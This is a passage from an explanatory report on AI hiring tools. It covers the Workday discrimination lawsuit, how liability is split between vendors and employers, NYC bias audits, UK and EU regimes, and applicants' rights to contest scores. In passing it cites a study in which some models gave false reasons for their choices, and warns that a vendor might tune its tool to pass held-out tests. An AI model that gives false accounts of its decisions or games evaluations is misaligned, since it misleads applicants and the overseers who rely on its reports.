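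In Lin's example of why the law needs to cover vendors, a vendor secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that uses the tool without knowing this has not discriminated intentionally, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Not every software company is an agent, however. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in the decision. The ruling does not address companies that develop the underlying language models. A developer that sells general access to a model looks more like the spreadsheet company than like Workday, although a court might disagree if the developer advertised the model for screening applicants.

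Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Employers can be liable for this too, so the agent theory adds a defendant without removing the employer's liability.

The recruiter who signs off is the least likely to be liable. Lin cites a 1993 decision in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the laws on race and age discrimination. The court reasoned that because Congress had exempted very small employers, it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. The court also expected employers facing lawsuits to control their staff.

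### One case for applicants over 40

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age discrimination claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the group to people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the result must have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. Lin left the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation.

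Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". People had to opt in by 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and just over 15,000 did.

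The people who joined the case do not have to show they would have got a job. Lin treated the alleged injury as having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen to weak and strong applicants alike. Applicants' qualifications will matter if the court has to decide who should receive money.

This ruling was preliminary too. The plaintiffs needed only to allege plausibly that the members had been subject to the same practice, and the ruling's only effect was that the court would notify people of the case. The age claim also depends on a disputed point of law. Workday cites decisions by two other federal appeals courts to argue that the age discrimination law allows employees, but not applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. Lin disagrees, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed in July 2026 to get permission for an immediate appeal. A higher court could still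 end the age claim without considering whether the tools treat older people fairly.

### The California ruling and Workday's defence

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's own discrimination law to proceed, even though some of the applicants live and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters and that the screening takes place there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law, an agent answers for its own conduct. An applicant therefore need not first prove that the employer broke the law. That could matter a great deal when an employer did not know how the tool worked.

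Lin also allowed a disability claim to proceed. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software penalises signs of illness such as gaps for medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. For the same reason, she struck out an argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it screens its own applicants with the same procedures.

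Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that the technology considers only qualifications. Considering only qualifications is a weak defence against disparate impact, since a tool can disadvantage a group without using race or age as an input. The claim that customers are in control is harder to reconcile with Workday's marketing. Mobley's complaint quotes a claim on Workday's website that the software can reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

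On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

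The argument about customers' settings is serious because, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics, one vendor's tools can have an adverse impact for some jobs and not for others. But if Lin accepts it, each applicant may have to sue alone over a score they have never seen. A vendor could then sell similar software to thousands of employers and avoid a collective case because no two had used it in quite the same way.

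Lin now has to examine the evidence on whether the applicants' situations are similar enough for them to bring their claims together, a stricter test than in 2025. If the plaintiffs win that ruling, they would still have to prove that the tools caused a disparity, and Workday could still defend the tools as necessary for choosing qualified people.

### Each side says the other has the data

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know which applicants the tools scored and what happened to them. They asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to produce it. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that under Workday's contract customers own their data, so the judge found that Workday did not control it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the outside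 organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's bias tests. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protects them, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could say in public that it tests for bias without giving up this protection. The court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) describes an earlier dispute in which Workday said it had no data on which groups the people in its bias evaluation belonged to. A company can test for bias without such data, such as by inferring groups from names, but outsiders can't tell how good Workday's tests were or what the results were.

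Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's clients, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results confidential. This is sensible advice for a company facing a lawsuit, but it means the threat of liability can lead a vendor to test more for bias but publish less of what it finds.

Workday must, however, give the plaintiffs reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools as its customers, and the reports may show whether it knew of possible disparities.

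### How the law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, as *BiasLab* (2026) notes, and divides the duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer. For a large company, fines for neglecting these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| | Provider | Deployer |
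|---|---|---|
| Testing | Manage risks, examine the data for bias, test accuracy | Watch how the system performs in use |
| Information | Write instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | Follow the instructions and tell workers about the system |
| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing | Supply relevant and representative input, where it controls the input |
| Records | Build in automatic logs and keep technical documents | Keep the logs for at least six months |
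| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand and override it | Appoint trained people with the authority to do so |

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them for hiring tools until 2 December 2027. European employers can therefore use the tools for another year before the duties in the table apply to them.

An employer also becomes a provider if it ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't sold for hiring, or if it builds its own screening system around a downloaded model. An employer that runs a small model in-house may therefore have to meet the obligations in both columns of the table.

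American states divide responsibility in different ways.

- **California.** Since October 2025, state regulations have expressly counted a company as an employer's agent if it performs a traditional hiring function with an automated system. Employers must keep data from such systems for four years. Courts may consider whether a company tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. A company that wants credit for good tests will probably have to disclose them.
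- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, an employer breaks the state's civil rights law if its use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect. It must also tell people that it uses AI for this purpose. The duties fall on the employer, so the vendor's share depends largely on their contract.
- **Colorado.** A 2024 law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers first delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new version relies mainly on documentation from developers and notices from deployers.

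In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private plaintiffs. Private lawsuits are rare, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), perhaps because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI and because such cases are complicated.

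### Does a person really make the final decision?

OpenAI's policy, Workday's defence and the EU's rules all depend on a human reviewer, but in some companies no one sees the rejected applications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a survey in which half of employers said their tools reject up to 50% of applications before anyone looks at them. The survey is only a rough indication, because a company that helps people write résumés ran it and "up to 50%" could mean very few.

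Even when a person makes the choice, the model's advice can determine the result. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington, tested this with 528 people and 16 occupations. Participants saw five candidates for a job and chose three to interview. Of the five, two were White men, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and one lacked the qualifications. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves so they could make them neutral or biased towards either group.

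Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

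Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants lost nothing by following the advice, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether they would have accepted a clearly worse candidate. The participants were also online volunteers, not recruiters who would have to work with the person they chose. But a biased model can do harm unnoticed when candidates are equally matched, and the participants did not correct for the bias.

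However, people don't simply copy a model. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) asked people to pick candidates for an occupation from real biographies, with help from narrow text classifiers. It checked their choices against each candidate's true occupation. More accurate classifiers led to more accurate choices, but some classifiers reduced bias in the combined decisions and others increased it. An employer therefore needs to test its reviewers and its model together, because a test of the model alone does not predict the final decisions.

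A better model can make reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters an AI assistant of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better assistant put in less effort, followed it more readily and made less accurate judgments than those with the worse one. An employer that replaces a small model with a stronger one could therefore weaken the human check just as it comes to trust the model more.

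Calling someone a "human reviewer" doesn't show whether they change any decisions. Under California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Recording how often reviewers overrule the tool would help to show whether they meet this test. Unless the tool is extremely accurate, a reviewer who approves 2,000 recommendations and rejects none is contributing very little.

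### How long the reviewer has

In the first section's example, a model passed 340 of 2,000 applicants and rejected the other 1,660, 40 of whom were suitable. Suppose one recruiter is responsible for all these decisions.

| Recruiter's time | Time per application, reading all 2,000 | Time per application, reading only the 340 |
|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 14 seconds | 1 minute 25 seconds |
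| One week (40 hours) | 1 minute 12 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Four weeks (160 hours) | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 28 minutes |

A recruiter with one day to sign off on all 2,000 decisions has time only to glance at a name, a job title and the model's score for each. Reading only the 340 allows a fairer review of each one, but the recruiter then has no part in the other 1,660 decisions, so nobody can honestly say that a person made them.

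Checking a random sample takes less time. Reading 100 of the rejected applications for five minutes each takes a little over eight hours and has a 92% chance of turning up at least one of the 40 suitable applicants. Finding one would show the employer that the tool is rejecting suitable people. On average, though, the check would find only two or three of the 40, and the rest would stay rejected unless the employer lowered the cut-off or read more applications.

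Reading every rejected application may take less staff time than vendors imply. At one minute each, Workday's 1.1 billion rejections would take 18 million hours to read. Spread evenly over 11,500 organisations and about four and a half years, that is roughly 350 hours a year per organisation, or a fifth of one person's job. Large employers would need far more time. A reader couldn't judge a close case in a minute, but could notice that the tool had rejected someone for a job they already do.

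### Who should be liable?

Liability gives a company a reason to look for errors, so it works best when it falls on whoever can find and fix them, but in hiring no single company can do both.

| If this party is liable | It has reason to test | It has reason to record | It cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Selection rates for each client and job, and the effect of each update | The model version, settings and score for every application | Whom the employer hired, and whether the criteria suit the job |
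| Employer | Whether the tool finds good people for its own jobs, and whether reviewers correct it | The cut-off, each overruled score and the final decision | How the tool works, and its results at other employers |

The case for vendor liability is strongest for errors built into the tool. Fixing the tool helps applicants at every employer that uses it, and the vendor can often see patterns that no single client can. Suppose a tool passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, an impact ratio of 0.8. An employer with 50 applicants from each group has about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A vendor with data on 1,000 applicants from each group, for the same job and settings, would almost certainly find one.

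But a vendor can't control everything that produces a disparity. Gaebler and colleagues found that which group does best can depend on the cut-off, which employers usually set. An employer can also ask for qualifications that have nothing to do with the job. If vendors were liable for those choices, they might refuse to let clients change any settings, even to make the tool fairer.

Employer liability puts pressure on the party that chooses the tool, can stop using it, and is the only one that can offer a wrongly rejected applicant an interview. Sellers quotes a lawyer who warns that employers answer for their vendors' mistakes, even when a vendor advertises its product as free of bias. A large employer can demand test results before it signs a contract, but a shop with ten employees can't, and will probably have to take the vendor's word.

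Shared liability fits this division of knowledge best. An applicant could claim against either the vendor or the employer, and the two companies could then settle who was at fault. Applicants usually can't tell whether the model or the cut-off rejected them, and they wouldn't have to work that out before claiming. Shared liability would also make both companies keep records and give each a reason to demand the other's.

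Two companies that share liability could spend years blaming each other, as the dispute over Workday's applicant data suggests. Shared liability would therefore need a rule that whoever stores the scores and outcomes must produce them for the court, even if the contract says someone else owns them. The companies could agree in advance on an identifier that links each score to the final decision. That link would be easy to record while the system is running and could be impossible to reconstruct later.

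Contracts could also undo shared liability, because a large vendor can make its customers promise to reimburse it for any claim. A small employer would then pay for a fault in software it could not inspect. A law that makes both liable would have to limit such clauses to give the vendor a reason to fix the tool.

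## Who audits these systems, and what have the audits found?

To hold a vendor or employer liable, a court or regulator needs evidence of how the scoring tool treated people, and rejected applicants can rarely supply it. An audit can provide that evidence, but how much it reveals depends on who does it and what data they can get.

| Auditor | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
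|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the vendor or employer | The scores and selection rates the client provides, sometimes the software itself | Data the client withholds |
| Regulator | Internal documents, staff and systems, if the law lets it demand them | Problems that nobody reports, unless it goes looking |
| Academic with data access | Individual records, sometimes across many employers | Whatever the company doesn't share, often including final hiring decisions |
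| Outsider using public access | Published audits, and how a tool responds to test applications | Real applicants' scores, the prompt, the settings and the cut-off |

Auditors with the best access are often the least free to report what they find. A company that pays for an audit may be able to keep the results private. Academics need a company's consent to use its data, as Bommasani and colleagues needed consent from pymetrics. Outsiders such as Webster need nobody's permission, but they can't see how an employer has set up its own tool.

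### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to help employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening job applicants but not searching for potential ones. It applies only to jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to one.

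The tool must also substantially assist or replace human discretion. DCWP's slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), list three ways a tool can do this: it is the only factor in a decision, it counts for more than any other factor, or it overrules a human decision. The law therefore covers an employer that rejects every CV scoring below 7, but probably not one that combines the same score with a recruiter's and gives the recruiter's 51% of the weight.

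An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. The city does not approve auditors. Vendors can commission an audit for their clients to use, but the employer is legally responsible for ensuring that the tool has been audited.

The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In this invented example with 400 applicants, each ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate in the same category.

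| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| Men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| White | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

The results by sex and by race are both above the warning level of 0.8. The tool selects Black women much less often than others, but this is visible only in the results for sex and race combined.

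If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, made up of 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

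None of these calculations tests whether the scores are correct, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery would get excellent impact ratios.

*NYC Local Law 144* requires the employer to publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

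The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws prohibit discrimination and the published figure might help someone sue.

### Why nobody can calculate a compliance rate

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

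The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that people carry more weight than the tool in its decisions. It might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or sent its notices by email. Or it might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

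Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but these audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general because employers have a reason to publish only good results. The researchers put the maximum penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500 and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, if not most, had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. This evidence doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results.

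### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, mostly of vendors' hiring products. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. This is compatible with the small share of low ratios in the earlier study, because each audit lists many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

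Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if every applicant with missing information belonged to it:

lowest rate = known selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

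highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.27. By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when Gerchick and colleagues assumed they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

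Even complete data might not describe the employer that publishes the audit, because an auditor may pool data from many employers and many kinds of job. Pooling can hide adverse impact in particular positions, as it did at pymetrics. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

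About one report in six used test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data, but the city sets no standards for it. Some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another case the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so these audits did not measure how the tools treat real people.

Basic facts were often missing too. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not identify when the employer started using the tool. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some companies replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence needed to compare them.

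Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the audit's public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

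### One problem or at least seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

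Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. One company can have several problems, so this does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. All 32 were on the list because researchers or campaigners had already found their audits, so neither count includes any company that used a covered tool and published nothing, which would be the more serious violation.

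DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the complaint system barely worked. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP also asks people for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer hasn't posted a notice. The department told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the small number of complaints is weak support for that view.

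The department blamed limited resources and accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had found.

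DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, that it now has a research and analytics division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that, shortly before a city council hearing on AI in October 2026, Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. The department is therefore better able to look for violations than it was during the state's review, but the added capacity does not yet show that its checks on bias audits have improved.

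City & State New York (2026) reports that, in another audit, the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

### Audits in Britain and self-assessment in the European Union

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, audited companies that make recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The companies took part voluntarily. Their products searched for candidates, scored CVs and assessed people through games or interviews, but the audits excluded generative AI. The findings therefore provide little evidence about an employer that prompts a small language model to score CVs.

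Unlike New York's bias audits, the ICO's audits examined accuracy, but only indirectly. The auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff, so they learned whether companies tested their tools, not how accurate the tools were. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) says that many companies monitored accuracy and bias. One had launched its product without a formal accuracy test, assuming it was "at least better than random". The product's grades were only advisory, and recruiters could correct them. The ICO warned that "better than random" would usually be too low a standard for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement.

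The auditors also found tools that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Some companies guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test for bias. The ICO concluded that the guesses were not accurate enough for this purpose and that companies often had no lawful basis for making them. Some companies tried to pass all responsibility for complying with data protection law to the recruiters using their tools.

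The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part, and the ICO followed up where serious risks remained. Because the companies cooperated, the auditors probably saw documents that an outsider would never have seen. But companies with something to hide could have refused to take part. The public report also doesn't name the companies, so an applicant can't find out which tools had problems.

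The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk tool on the market. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves. They check their quality controls, technical documents and monitoring plans against the law, then sign a declaration that the tool complies. No outside body has to examine the tool first, although national authorities can investigate later.

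| | New York City | UK regulator's audits | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An auditor the employer or vendor hires | The regulator | The provider |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for covered tools | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Does it cover accuracy? | No | Yes, by checking whether the company tested it | Yes |
| What prompts a repeat? | A year has passed | No fixed rule | A substantial change to the tool |

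The European approach covers more of what matters to an applicant than New York's, but it relies on the provider to find problems in its own product. New York requires an independent auditor to do a much narrower calculation.

### What an adequate audit would need

An audit of bulk scoring should first measure error rates on real applications, including rejected ones. In the earlier example, a model passed 340 of 2,000 applicants, including 160 of the 200 who were suitable. If recruiters read a random 200 of the CVs that passed and 400 of those that failed, without seeing the scores, they would find about 94 suitable people among the passes and ten among the failures. Scaling these counts up to all 2,000 applicants gives a sensitivity of about 80%, plus or minus roughly 9 percentage points. A second recruiter should read some of the same CVs, because the estimate depends on how reliable the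 recruiters' judgments are.

The audit should report selection rates for each position and group, at the cut-off the employer uses. For positions with few applicants, the auditor could combine similar jobs, provided the report lists them and gives a margin of error. The audit should also cover more than race and sex. Mobley's case against Workday also concerns age and disability, and New York's law doesn't require employers to check for bias by either.

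Scoring 500 applications five times costs about $1 at Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, and the auditor can then report how many people pass on some runs and fail on others. Scoring slightly reworded versions of the same CVs would show whether presentation changes the result, as it often did in Chen and Xiao's study. Neither test can replace the check on accuracy.

Every audit should identify the exact model version, prompt, settings and cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues could not interpret changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same product, partly because the reports did not say whether the product had changed. They also recommend a public archive that keeps old audits, so that a company cannot quietly replace an unfavorable one.

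A yearly audit is too infrequent if the vendor updates the model every few months. The employer can keep the 600 CVs that its recruiters have labelled and run them through each new version before using it. If the new version changes the result for 60 people, the employer can use the labels to check whether those changes are mostly improvements. The labels remain valid only while the job's requirements stay the same. The employer should also replace some of the CVs regularly and withhold them all from the vendor, which might otherwise adjust the tool to do well on them.

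### Cost, trade secrets and missing data

Employers can reasonably object to the time such an audit takes. At five minutes each, reading 600 CVs takes 50 hours, while reading all 2,000 takes 167, so for a single vacancy the audit would use up much of the time the model saves. But an employer that fills 20 similar vacancies with the same model, prompt and criteria could spread the 50 hours over 40,000 applications. For small employers, the vendor could organise a shared audit, as long as it reports the results for each type of job. A company that would use the tool only once and can't check it has a strong reason to have people read the CVs instead.

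Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, because auditors need the tool's outputs, not its code, to measure errors and selection rates. An auditor who needs to look inside can test the model over a remote connection without receiving a copy, an arrangement that Gerchick and colleagues recommend lawmakers consider. A vendor could also let the auditor read the prompt in confidence and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the text. Outsiders could then tell whether the audited prompt was still in use without being able to copy it.

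Missing demographic data is harder to deal with, because nobody can make applicants state their race or disability. New York's rules forbid auditors to fill the gaps with guesses, which can hide a disparity between groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size, an impact ratio of 0.70. If software guesses the wrong group for one person in five, the measured rates become 47% and 38%, and the ratio rises to 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold commonly used to flag possible bias.

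Asking applicants directly for demographic data is better, with an explanation that their answers will be used only to check for bias. The ICO praised a company that did this in an optional survey after its assessment. The company kept people who had not answered in a separate dataset and used that to test the tool again. Auditors should also publish the selection rate for people who don't answer, along with the range of impact ratios possible given the missing answers. They can supplement this with a correspondence experiment on real applications, which requires no demographic data.

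## How can a person challenge a score or a rank?

An audit can show that a tool rejects suitable people, but they stay rejected unless somebody reopens their applications. To get a result changed, a person usually has to learn that a model was used, see its inputs and reasons, correct any wrong data, dispute the judgment itself, reach somebody who can change it, and get a remedy.

### One rejected applicant

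Suppose Ana is one of the 40 suitable people whom the model rejected in the earlier example with 2,000 applicants. The job requires five years of payroll experience and she has six. Her CV has two columns, and the text extraction software lost the dates of one job, so the text passed to the model showed only three years. The model gave her 6 out of 10, below the cut-off of 7, and no recruiter read her CV.

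Ana gets an email that doesn't mention a model. Real applicants may have only small clues that a model was involved. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. According to the complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), the application link included the vendor's name, Eightfold, but nobody gave her a separate notice that Eightfold would compile a report on her. The recipients of the cancelled humanities grants had even fewer clues.

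If Ana does find out, she won't see the problem in her own copy of the CV, because the dates are there. She needs the text the model received, along with the criteria, her score and the cut-off. A written explanation from the model could mislead her, since some models in Castleman and colleagues' study gave false reasons for their choices.

Correcting the dates is easy, because Ana can prove them. But a corrected record doesn't change the result unless the employer scores her again.

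Disputing the judgment is harder. Suppose the software had extracted the dates correctly, but the model had given Ana little credit for running a charity's payroll. No document can prove that her 6 should have been a 7. Someone who knows the job and has the authority to put her through must read her CV and decide. It is not a review if a support agent only confirms that the system gave her a 6.

Even if a recruiter agrees with Ana, the employer may already have filled the job. It could still interview her for the next similar vacancy or pay her compensation, but it can't easily give her back the chance she lost.

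### What two European judgments add

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these steps. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

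European data protection authorities accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically before it can offer anyone a contract. Ana's employer might therefore be allowed to reject her automatically, but she could still insist that a person look at her case.

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another make the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the woman could have had nobody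 to ask about her score, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The case was about credit, but the reasoning also fits a vendor whose score determines which CVs a recruiter reads. How the ruling applies is less clear when the recruiter also considers other information. The recruiter probably still draws strongly on the score if they overrule one in fifty, but may not if they overrule a third.

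In February 2025, the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

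A language model makes this kind of explanation easy to produce. The employer can restore the missing dates, leave everything else unchanged and score the CV again. If Ana's 6 becomes an 8, the missing dates may be the reason. But Chen and Xiao found that small models often change their decisions when only the presentation changes, so the employer should test several differently worded versions, with and without the dates, before telling Ana that the dates were the reason.

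### Which rights apply, and when

| Route | Status in December 2026 | What a person can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force since 2018 | Information about the logic, human intervention, a chance to contest | Covers only solely automated decisions |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Probably unusable in hiring until 2 December 2027 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a new decision |
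| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention, a chance to contest | Covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement |
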